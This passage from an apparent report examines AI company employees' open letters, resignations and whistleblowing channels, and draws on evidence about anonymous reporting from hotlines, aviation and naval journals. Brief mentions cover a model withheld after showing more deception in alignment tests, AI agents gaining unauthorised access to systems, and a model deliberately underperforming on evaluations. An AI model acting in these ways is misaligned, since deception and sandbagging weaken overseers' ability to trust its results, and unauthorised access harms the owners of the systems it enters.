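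Eleven of the letter's 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees all signed anonymously, as did two of the former ones. Of the seven signatories who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at one of the companies. Three eminent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter, which gave it some of the authority that the anonymous signatories could not.

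OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement clause less than two weeks earlier, so the signatories were partly asking other companies to do the same and OpenAI to make the change permanent. None of the main developers appears to have met all four requests since then.

| What the signatories asked companies to promise | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and no use of vested pay to punish it | OpenAI and Anthropic have largely done this. Little is public about Google DeepMind and xAI. |
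| A verifiably anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation | California requires large developers to run an anonymous channel that reaches their directors. None is known to offer one that reaches all three audiences. |
| A culture of open criticism, with freedom to raise concerns publicly as long as trade secrets stay protected | Staff at several companies criticise the industry openly. OpenAI's policy does not protect reports to outside safety organisations. |
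| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic claimed broad protection in a 2025 survey. The policies that OpenAI and Anthropic publish do not clearly promise it. |

The last request is the most contentious because it would sometimes allow an employee to publish confidential information. Hilton and colleagues limited it by accepting that nobody should release such information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel once one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. A company could reasonably object that the employee herself would decide when the other processes had failed, but this objection is much weaker if the company has never built the channel.

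Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) described the letter as part of a pattern seen at other technology companies. Executives support a team of idealistic employees for a while, then lose interest and cut its funding. Some of the employees speak out, and the company dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. At Meta, this process led Frances Haugen to become a whistleblower.

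### We Will Not Be Divided

In February 2026, Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance of American citizens or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI for the permission Anthropic had withheld. Staff at both companies signed a letter urging their leaders to stand together and refuse permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight.

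The signatories believed that the Pentagon was playing on each company's fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote. Verified anonymous signatures work well for showing employees where others stand. An OpenAI employee who wants to know whether people at Google would refuse needs a reliable count more than their names, and the organisers could provide that count while protecting the people included in it.

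The letter gained signatures quickly. Early on, it had nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google, according to The Decoder. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later counted more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. It reported that about half had given their names and that all were verified current employees. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 in March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put it at almost a thousand. Each new signature made signing a little safer, since an employer would find it harder to single anyone out.

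At the same time, more than 100 Google AI employees sent a letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on Google's Gemini models. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position, so he was likely to listen. In March, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They signed "in a personal capacity". This phrase makes clear that the employer has not approved the statement, but it gives the employee little protection by itself.

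### Pacing the Frontier

Pacing the Frontier appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. Because competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

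Several signatories ran the companies in question. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) listed Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement after it went live. Willison (2026) reported that it had 1,324 signatories by 2 August.

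The endorsements made signing much safer at those two companies. A manager at Anthropic could hardly punish an engineer for agreeing with the chief executive. This may be one reason three-quarters of the early signatories gave their names, whereas all the serving OpenAI staff who signed the 2024 letter had withheld theirs. Addressing the request to the government also helped, because nobody had to accuse an employer. Even so, 267 people signed anonymously. Some may have signed before they knew their employer's position, and others may have been worried about future employers or online critics.

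A signature is also less informative when the boss has signed, because some employees may sign to fit in, and a reader can't tell them apart from people who would have signed anyway. Andrew Trask roughly estimated the share of staff who had signed by dividing each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn. His figures, which Mowshowitz reproduced, were about 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. Anthropic's higher share could reflect its chief executive's example, but the company has also long attracted people who worry about AI risk.

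The protection covers only the endorsed statement, not what the employee says afterward. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, are both on the July list. OpenAI gave the handling of sensitive information as its reason, and nothing suggests that their signatures played a part. Still, the dismissals gave any employee who took the company's endorsement to mean that all outspokenness was welcome a reason to reconsider.

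The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected several objections from critics. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. An international effort would answer him only if China joined. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the companies' leaders, "They could just stop." This is a fair challenge to a chief executive, who could at least slow part of the work, but not to an engineer without that power. Other critics suspected large companies of seeking rules that would keep smaller rivals out.

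Politicians took up the idea within weeks. In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier developers in a letter to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). At the end of the month, the heads of the main developers signed their voluntary accord with President Trump. Neither is the international effort that the statement's signatories requested, and the Hugging Face incident had also alarmed politicians, so it is hard to say how much the statement contributed. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post doubted that the statement would change government policy at all, but thought staff letters worked when they put pressure on management, citing the OpenAI employees who pressed the board to bring back Sam Altman.

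### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon also signed Pacing the Frontier by name. He was a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a very large amount of data, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

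In a passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. He said this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives and senior researchers often toned down their language for the press. He urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

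The next day he explained that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic equity is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the risk.

Coxon did not accuse either company of specific wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He considered the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure around it, but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out, he did not call it fake.

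Critics mainly objected to this lack of specifics. The journalist Ian Krietzberg told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic" because he had revealed no private information about their practices. Another critic expected such general warnings to increase public fear and lead to "terrible policy". Krietzberg was right that Coxon had revealed nothing private, but Coxon would have risked a lawsuit by publishing test results or training plans. His colleagues could also confirm his claim about what they believed without revealing any secrets.

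### Serving staff and the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Two of Coxon's colleagues confirmed much of what he had written almost at once, under their own names. "Jacob is correct here," wrote Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next ten years above 10 per cent, whereas Coxon had written about the end of the decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. The statement about planning is more useful to an outsider than the percentage, because it describes the state of the company's work and comes from someone who leads part of it.

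Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind also made public statements that week. Hubinger, Marks, Steele and Kirsch had all signed Pacing the Frontier by name in July, and their later statements went further than its cautious text.

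Amodei's essay and Altman's offer to slow down alongside rivals came within days of Coxon's resignation. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations, The Irish Times reported, and Representative Ro Khanna proposed a federal AI agency. Altman was already moving in this direction before Coxon resigned. In July, after the Hugging Face breach, he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The resignation may therefore have affected the timing of these statements more than their substance.

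Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon's post. According to The Irish Times, the coalition aims to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin acknowledged that many people at AI companies might be wondering whether to leave, and encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

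Unlike an open letter, which is finished once it is published, a lasting coalition could check six months later whether the company had kept its promise. It could also support a member who got into trouble. Its effectiveness would depend largely on how many people joined and whether they were willing to act together. The newspaper gave no membership figure.

### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic entitled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He admitted that resigning in this way had become "something of a cliché". He could describe part of OpenAI's safety work in detail because he had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework during his three and a half years there, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

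Robinson mainly criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding the problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this approach is bound to fail from time to time, and that more capable models make each failure worse. In his view, "the time for trial and error is over". He wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quoted the two changes he considered urgent: companies should draw on safety expertise from other fields, and researchers need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before much more capable systems are built.

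This is a more specific criticism than Coxon's, since readers can compare iterative deployment with how airports and reactors operate. But like Coxon, Robinson relied largely on incidents that OpenAI had already disclosed, such as the Hugging Face breach. He said he had hired a public relations firm and that the decision to speak was his alone. The firm's involvement may explain how widely the essay was read, but it doesn't affect whether he was right.

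OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could "safely manage and secure". The company said it paused training or held back models when necessary, and that it was strengthening its security, monitoring and work with outside evaluators. These measures address some of the failures Robinson described, but not his claim that the company's confidence leads it to fix problems only after they arise.

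OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September, after the model had performed poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception. The essay appeared five days later, so it cannot have caused the cancellation. Both sides can cite the cancellation, because OpenAI did hold back a model when its tests went badly, but it had planned to release that model and discovered the problem late. After the essay, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly agreed with the core of Robinson's critique. Robinson expected stronger incentives for safety to come only from outside the companies, which helps to explain why he left.

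### Leaving or staying

On 8 October, five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. In 2024 he had endorsed a letter that asked companies to make it safer for staff to speak up.

Whether that is good advice depends partly on the employee's job. Coxon's work in pretraining helped make models more capable, so his departure took a little effort away from the race he objected to. The effect of a safety researcher leaving is harder to predict. The company may replace her with someone less careful, or with nobody. But a well-written safety report can make a hasty release look responsible, so if she stays and keeps writing such reports, she may help the company more than the public.

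Employees who stay can see unreleased models and know what the company is doing now, while a former employee's knowledge becomes out of date within months. Hubinger's statement about superintelligence carried weight because he was describing the company's current plans. Current employees can also threaten to leave. Mowshowitz expects AI employees to lose this leverage over time, and urged them to organise and speak up before it is too late. His argument supports acting soon, which someone could do by staying or by leaving.

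An employee may also justify staying by reasoning that her company is safer than its rivals, so helping it succeed makes the world safer. Coxon described the same reasoning at Anthropic, and told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. The reasoning is not necessarily wrong, since some companies are more careful than others. But it could justify almost any decision, so someone who stays to keep her influence might do well to decide in advance what would convince her that she has none.

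The events of September do not show whether resigning or speaking out while staying works better, because people did both at once. Coxon's resignation gave his colleagues an occasion to speak, and their statements made his claims much harder to dismiss as exaggeration by someone who had been at Anthropic for four months. They might have said less if he had stayed, and if they had all left with him, nobody inside Anthropic could have confirmed his claims about its staff.

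William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who signed the 2024 letter as former OpenAI employees, appear on the 2026 list as employees of Anthropic, where Ziegler has reviewed the company's risk assessments. Neel Nanda, the only serving employee to sign the 2024 letter by name, is still at Google DeepMind. Daniel Kokotajlo left the industry and now publishes scenarios and plans for AI policy. Signing did not end these careers, but all four were well-regarded specialists, and a junior employee might have found it harder to get the next job.

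### People who do not speak

These letters and resignations do not show how many people wanted to speak but decided against it. By Trask's rough count, about 96% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had not signed Pacing the Frontier at the time. Some presumably disagreed with it, others had not heard of it or never sign anything, and some may have been afraid, but readers cannot use the list of signatures to tell these groups apart.

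Anonymous signatures give some indication of how many employees are afraid to speak under their own names. On the July list, 267 people signed anonymously, even though the request was mild and some of their chief executives supported it. The number of frightened employees could be much higher, because anyone who did not trust the organisers to keep a secret would not have signed. It could also be somewhat lower, because people can have other reasons for keeping their names off a website.

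Quitting in public is easier for someone with savings, a strong reputation and no visa tied to her job than for someone who supports a family on her salary. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity but kept what he had earned at OpenAI. Reporters don't cover people who leave quietly, so public resignations are a poor measure of how dissatisfied the staff are.

Surveys avoid part of the problem because they do not depend on people coming forward. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cited, the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, and at 10% when asked about losing control of advanced systems. Serious concern was therefore common in the field four years before Coxon's post. But those researchers worked in many places, and the survey covered their views on AI, not whether they felt able to share them with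 their employers.

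## What is known about named and anonymous reporting

No published study appears to have compared AI company staff who raised safety concerns under their own names with colleagues who did so anonymously. The evidence comes from other industries, and most of it concerns fraud, harassment and workplace accidents. These findings may apply only partly to AI safety concerns, because it is much harder to establish that a model is too dangerous to release than to establish whether an invoice was false or a machine lacked a guard, which an investigator can usually do.

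### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied past whistleblowers to advise governments on setting up a reporting office for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and news articles and recording 58 facts. Where the sources did not settle a question, they gave the results as a range.

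At least 87% of the whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive. Half of them first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 20–30% lost their jobs unjustly. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

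Only four of the 30 sought anonymity: Chelsea Manning, Reality Winner, Thomas Tamm and the source of the Panama Papers. Manning and Winner did not stay anonymous. Tamm was a confidential source rather than an anonymous one, because the New York Times reporters he spoke to knew who he was. All four took their information to journalists or to WikiLeaks, so the sample provides almost no evidence about anonymous reports inside a company.

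Beri and Baker don't think 13% is typical. A named whistleblower makes a better news story, so lists of famous cases probably leave out many anonymous ones. They also suspect that stress kept some people from thinking carefully about how to protect themselves. In one study they cite, half of 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry reported stress-related health problems. Others may have gone public deliberately, because it is harder to punish someone discreetly when everyone knows what she reported.

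The sample also leaves out people who reported without success and people who said nothing. Its retaliation rate is probably higher than the rate for whistleblowers in general, because an unjust dismissal helps make a case famous. Four anonymous cases are too few to show whether reporting anonymously reduces retaliation.

The finding that people report internally before they report externally is more reliable, because it also appears in research that did not rely on famous cases. Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo at OpenAI followed a similar path. Beri and Baker also expect whistleblowers in AI to suffer socially because the field is tight-knit. That seems likely, but their evidence is Aschenbrenner's description of San Francisco's AI researchers as a small circle who work and socialise together.

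### Reports to company hotlines

Hotline records include ordinary reports that never become famous. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells reporting systems to companies including Anthropic, but the published figures do not list AI developers separately.

In the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another provider, found that 56% of its cases were anonymous. The median counts small and large organisations equally, but large ones generally have a lower share of anonymous reports. If NAVEX's figures for each type of report are weighted by how common that type is, the anonymous share across all reports is under a third.

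In the median organisation, investigators confirmed 50% of named reports at least in part, compared with 34% of anonymous ones. The true gap may be wider, because NAVEX leaves out reports that investigators closed for lack of information, and anonymous reports are presumably more likely to be closed for that reason.

It would be a mistake to conclude that people who hide their names are less truthful. They use different channels from people who sign.

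| How the report arrived (medians for 2025) | Anonymous | Confirmed at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 71% | 39% |
| Telephone hotline | 50% | 33% |
| Other, such as a conversation or an email | 3% | 60% |

Reports made in conversation or by email nearly always include the reporter's name, and investigators confirm most of them. Perhaps people take a problem to a manager when they can easily prove it. Website reports are anonymous more often than hotline calls, yet investigators confirm more of them. Rates of anonymity and confirmation also vary by subject. Across all organisations, only 7% of reports about imminent threats were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 83% of all reports on that subject. For discrimination, 40% of reports were anonymous and investigators confirmed 32% of all reports. A fair comparison of named and anonymous reports would use reports of the same kind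 that arrived through the same channel.

Investigators can follow up more easily with reporters who give their names. In the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system after filing, up from 26% a year earlier. The rest could not have answered questions investigators left there. NAVEX also notes that investigations of named reports are generally shorter. But people who report under their own names and then complain of retaliation may find it hard to prove. Investigators confirmed only 16% of retaliation reports, compared with a median of 44% for all reports.

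### Whether reporting prevents harm

AIWI supports its case for open reporting systems with *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which linked a higher volume of internal reports to fewer fines and lawsuits. Stubben and Welch gave effect sizes for an earlier version, covering more than 900 companies, in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Companies that used their reporting systems one standard deviation more, a fairly large difference, had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. Stubben and Welch found no sign that companies with more use of internal systems also had more reports to regulators.

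Good management could explain both the higher number of reports and the lower number of lawsuits. Companies that used their reporting systems heavily also tended to be more profitable, and companies with weak governance used theirs less.

*The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) came closer to showing cause and effect. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, used a cutoff to decide which safety violations to announce in a press release. Whether a violation fell just above or just below the cutoff was largely luck, so comparing the two groups resembles an experiment. After a press release, whistleblower tips about nearby facilities in the same industry rose by about 15%. The extra tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries.

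This is good evidence that tips from staff can prevent harm when a regulator acts on them. OSHA can send an inspector to a factory, but California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene over a dangerous model if the developer has broken no law. Both studies are about the number of reports, and neither shows whether the signed reports did more of the good than the anonymous ones.

### Whether investigators believe anonymous reports

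Experiments can isolate the effect of a name by giving investigators the same allegation with and without one. In *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012) asked 79 heads and deputy heads of internal audit to evaluate reports of financial misconduct from either a named or an anonymous source. The auditors rated the anonymous reports as less credible. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be modest. More credible allegations did not always receive more resources. The auditors rated allegations that someone had exploited serious weaknesses in the company's controls as less credible than allegations that someone had got around the controls, but they assigned more resources to investigating the weaknesses.

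Anonymous reporters may be at a disadvantage mostly because they don't communicate with investigators after reporting. Posey, Young and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*, had investigators assess simulated online reports. The investigators found anonymous whistleblowers less credible than named ones when communication went only one way. When the whistleblower and an investigator exchanged messages, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and the investigators devoted similar resources to both kinds of report. This suggests that anonymous reporters can recover much of the lost trust by answering questions, though it doesn't prove that they become as credible as named ones. OpenAI's reporting line allows this kind of exchange. NAVEX's figures suggest that most anonymous reporters never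 engage in one.

Another experiment should no longer count as evidence. James Hunton and Jacob Rose reported in 2010 that an anonymous allegation might be less effective with members of company audit committees, and their publisher promoted the result to the press. The journal retracted the paper in 2015, according to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015). Hunton had generated the data and provided no evidence that they were valid, and his university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies. Rose, who also co-wrote the 2012 experiment, requested the retraction.

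None of these experiments involved AI. A name probably matters more when a claim rests on expert judgment. An auditor can check a payment no matter who reports it. But if someone says that a model is deliberately doing badly on its tests, the auditor will want to know how much experience that person has testing models. Naval officers have made a similar point in their dispute over anonymous articles.

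### Aviation's confidential reports

American aviation has a reporting system that uses the reporter's name at first and then removes it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, set up the voluntary programme in 1975. It soon decided that NASA should receive the reports, because people would tell more to a body that could not punish them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules for the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

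A pilot who has made a mistake or noticed a hazard describes it on an online or paper form, which has a strip for the pilot's name and contact details. NASA's staff screen the report and can contact the pilot if something is unclear. They then time-stamp the strip and return it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy, and delete anything else that could identify the people involved. The report is therefore confidential when it arrives and anonymous afterwards. The current rules require NASA to remove the identifying details "within a timely manner", whereas an older version, the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, gave 72 hours as the normal limit. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

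The FAA may not use the report to take action against the pilot. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record a finding, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend his licence if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and does not suggest that he is unfit to fly. The pilot must also have had no FAA finding of a violation in the previous five years, and must prove that he filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when he should have become aware of it. The returned strip helps him prove when he filed.

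In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, described using NASA's reporting system. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction, so he thought he had permission to enter busy airspace when the controller had told him to stay out. Nothing happened, but the same misunderstanding could have caused a collision on another day. He reported it because NASA had no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the outcome. NASA keeps identities secret but publishes a database of reports and a regular bulletin so other pilots can learn from them.

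The system does not cover the most serious events, which are accidents and crimes. NASA warns people not to report these through it, and forwards any such reports to the authorities with the name still attached. Once NASA has returned the identification strip, nobody can ask the pilot follow-up questions. NASA can pass on a warning but cannot order an airline or an airport to change anything. The waiver covers only the FAA's penalties, so an airline can still discipline its own pilot. Because reporting is voluntary, an increase in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous or only that more pilots are reporting.

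### The case for copying it in AI

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers need an anonymous, no-fault reporting system modelled on aviation's. The title refers to what happens when an organisation breaks a safety norm, nothing goes wrong, and the breach gradually comes to seem normal. Engineers had recorded seal damage on earlier flights before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, and each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. Barkett and colleagues think that competition puts AI developers under similar pressure, and that news of small failures often stays with the team that saw them. An outside system could collect reports of such failures from many teams and check them for patterns.

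Reporting also has limits. Barkett and colleagues found that people had raised concerns through the proper channels in all three disasters they studied. The night before the Challenger launch, for example, engineers at the company that made the rocket boosters argued against it in a conference call with NASA. Everyone on the call knew who was objecting, and managers overruled the engineers. Barkett and colleagues therefore also want companies to answer documented safety objections in writing and to send the objections up a separate chain of command. They concede that what is publicly known about AI companies fits their theory but would also fit organisations learning under difficult conditions.

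In August 2026, a group of technology companies proposed a similar system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as an example. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report incidents in which an AI system gained unauthorised access to someone else's system, and certain near misses. They would send a confidential first report within four business days and, where appropriate, publish a preliminary account within 30 days. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, also considers voluntary channels generally better than formal incident reporting for near misses and other early warnings.

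SAFE would do little for an individual employee, because organisations would submit the reports. It would not help her if her managers preferred not to report an incident. Accascina's main criticism was that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, since member organisations would run it and governments could only observe. It also offers companies no legal protection for what they disclose. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that pilots report because they receive limited immunity for doing so, and that lawmakers were unlikely to offer AI companies the same after a summer of containment failures.

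A version for individual staff would face two further problems. The first is protection from punishment. A pilot worries largely about the regulator, which can promise not to punish him. An AI researcher worries mainly about her employer, and since no outside agency can make that promise on the employer's behalf, she would have to rely on laws against retaliation. The second problem is that there are few frontier developers. A report about a missed radio call could have come from any of thousands of pilots, whereas a description of an unreleased model might identify the company and perhaps the team. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, lists the reporter's anonymity among seven features that designers have to decide on, and it may be one of the hardest to provide at AI developers.

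### When to use a name

An anonymous report works best when someone can check the facts without the author's help. If an employee writes that a team switched off monitoring on a particular date, an investigator can look at the logs. Anonymity also makes a first report less frightening, which matters in companies where many staff do not know or trust the official procedures. A confidential report is better when the investigator will need explanations, or when the evidence is scattered across conversations and files. If the concern is mainly about judgment, such as whether a safeguard is strong enough, signing the report lets colleagues consider the author's experience and argue with her directly.

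That advice assumes that leaving out a name hides the author, which may not be true in a small team. Suppose a team of six at a frontier developer, led by Grace, tests whether a new model can break into computer networks. On a call, Grace tells the others to leave the two hardest tasks out of the summary for executives. The next day, one of them reports this anonymously, quoting her words and the scores on both tasks. The compliance team shows Grace the report to give her a fair chance to respond.

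Grace knows she didn't write it, which leaves five people. Only Ben, Chloe and Emeka had opened the file with the scores, and Emeka missed the call, so it must be Ben or Chloe. Straight after the call, Chloe asked in the team's chat channel why the tasks were missing. If Grace thinks someone who has already objected is four times as likely to file a report as someone who hasn't, she will be 80% sure that Chloe wrote it.

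She may be wrong. Ben might have kept quiet in the channel because he was planning to report. Chloe could then miss out on a promotion over a report she had nothing to do with, while Ben stayed anonymous.

The author could have left out the scores and the quotation. Then all five, and anyone else who had noticed the gap in the summary, would be plausible suspects. But the compliance team would know only that someone thought a summary was incomplete, and would probably have to ask Grace about it anyway.

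If the report were confidential, the compliance team could avoid this. Before showing Grace anything, they could ask the author who else had seen the scores. They could then request the full results of every evaluation from that quarter, so that the request did not point to one team. An anonymous author can get some of the same protection by stating in the report which details would identify her and by logging back in to answer questions.

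## Signed criticism in the armed forces

American officers have criticised their own services in print, under their own names, since the nineteenth century, even though the services can court-martial them for disrespect and keep many of their own weaknesses secret. Naval officers mostly publish such criticism in *Proceedings*, the journal of the US Naval Institute, which dates from 1873. According to the masthead in GG Archives' *US Naval Institute Proceedings* (1999), the institute is a private, self-supporting professional society, not a government agency. The Navy therefore doesn't own the journal, although it employs many of the people who write for it.

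Much of the criticism is about everyday matters. In July 2003 a lieutenant named O'Neal published an article about ships that had too many junior officers and too few real jobs for them. Van Schaik (2003), an ensign two ranks below him, replied in the letters column under a heading taken from O'Neal's article, *Why I Am Failing My Junior Officers*. He accepted the figures, because his own frigate also had 165% of the officers it was meant to have, but wrote that every new ensign on his ship got a significant job leading sailors. Readers knew who both men were, so they could see that the disagreement came from experience on different ships. According to Proceedings' *Submission Guidelines*, letters may run to 500 words, and the letters column is where the journal's "independent forum gets a workout."

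### The dispute over anonymous articles

In February 2003 Admiral Tom Marfiak, the publisher of the U.S. Naval Institute, proposed printing some articles anonymously to protect their authors from retaliation by superiors. Captain Jan van Tol objected in the April issue of the institute's journal, Proceedings. He thought officers exaggerated the danger but admitted recent events had given them some reason to fear it. In the 1990s he had watched senior officers check who was listening before they discussed controversial subjects, and the journal's top editor had nearly lost the job over a satirical article.

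Van Tol argued that if the Navy really was punishing honest writers, anonymity would make the problem worse, because officers would learn to hide instead of standing by their views. He wanted the Navy's leaders to punish any senior officer who retaliated against or intimidated juniors. He cited Vice Admiral John Nathman as a model because Nathman had spoken frankly in public about the fleet's poor readiness. In May 2000, a senator asked Admiral Vern Clark, who was about to become head of the Navy, whether Nathman would suffer for it, and Clark said Nathman would not. However, a lieutenant has much less protection than a vice admiral whose career interests a senator.

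Captain Bowdish, who taught at the Marine Corps staff college, defended unsigned articles in a 2004 piece for the U.S. Naval Institute. He pointed to three authors whose work had reportedly got them into trouble, including Captain Pete Deutermann, who had exposed limitations of the Aegis air-defence system. His source for these cases was an article by one of the three, so the evidence is weak. Bowdish also relied on a 1995 Supreme Court ruling that protects anonymous pamphlets from government bans, but that ruling doesn't oblige a private journal to print unsigned work.

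Bowdish's figures on who wrote for the journal are more persuasive. Admirals, generals and senior defence officials wrote about 9% of the articles in 1970 and nearly 21% in 2000. He thought this made the journal look like a mouthpiece for official policy, and he doubted that any ambitious junior officer would argue with an admiral in print. He suggested publishing fewer articles by senior people and asking them to pose questions for juniors to answer. These changes would have made it easier for junior officers to write under their own names.

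The journal eventually settled much closer to van Tol's position. In 2019 its editor, Bill Hamblet, wrote in Proceedings that it would publish an article without a name only if he recommended it and the Editorial Board approved. The author has to make a compelling case for secrecy, and the topic has to be critically important. The staff check the facts and must know who the author is, so authorship is confidential rather than anonymous. The most recent example the institute could find was an unnamed officer's article about the military's anthrax vaccinations, from March 2000. Marfiak's proposal therefore seems to have produced no unsigned articles in the 16 years that followed.

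The institute is more relaxed about pseudonyms on its blog. A writer has posted there every week since 2008 as CDR Salamander, and some of the staff know who he is. For another contributor, the Salty Millennial, the pseudonym was apparently a step towards signing. After several months he revealed that he was Lieutenant Commander Jimmy Drennan, and he later published a signed article in the journal on the duty to dissent.

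Hamblet himself had objected to anonymity since 2001, when admirals complained anonymously to reporters about the closure of a training range in Puerto Rico. He wrote then that this taught junior officers that it was unsafe to disagree openly. His rule is easier to carry out than van Tol's demand for punishment, because an editor can keep a name secret but has no power over an admiral who gives a critic a lukewarm performance report.

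### Admiral Sims's letter

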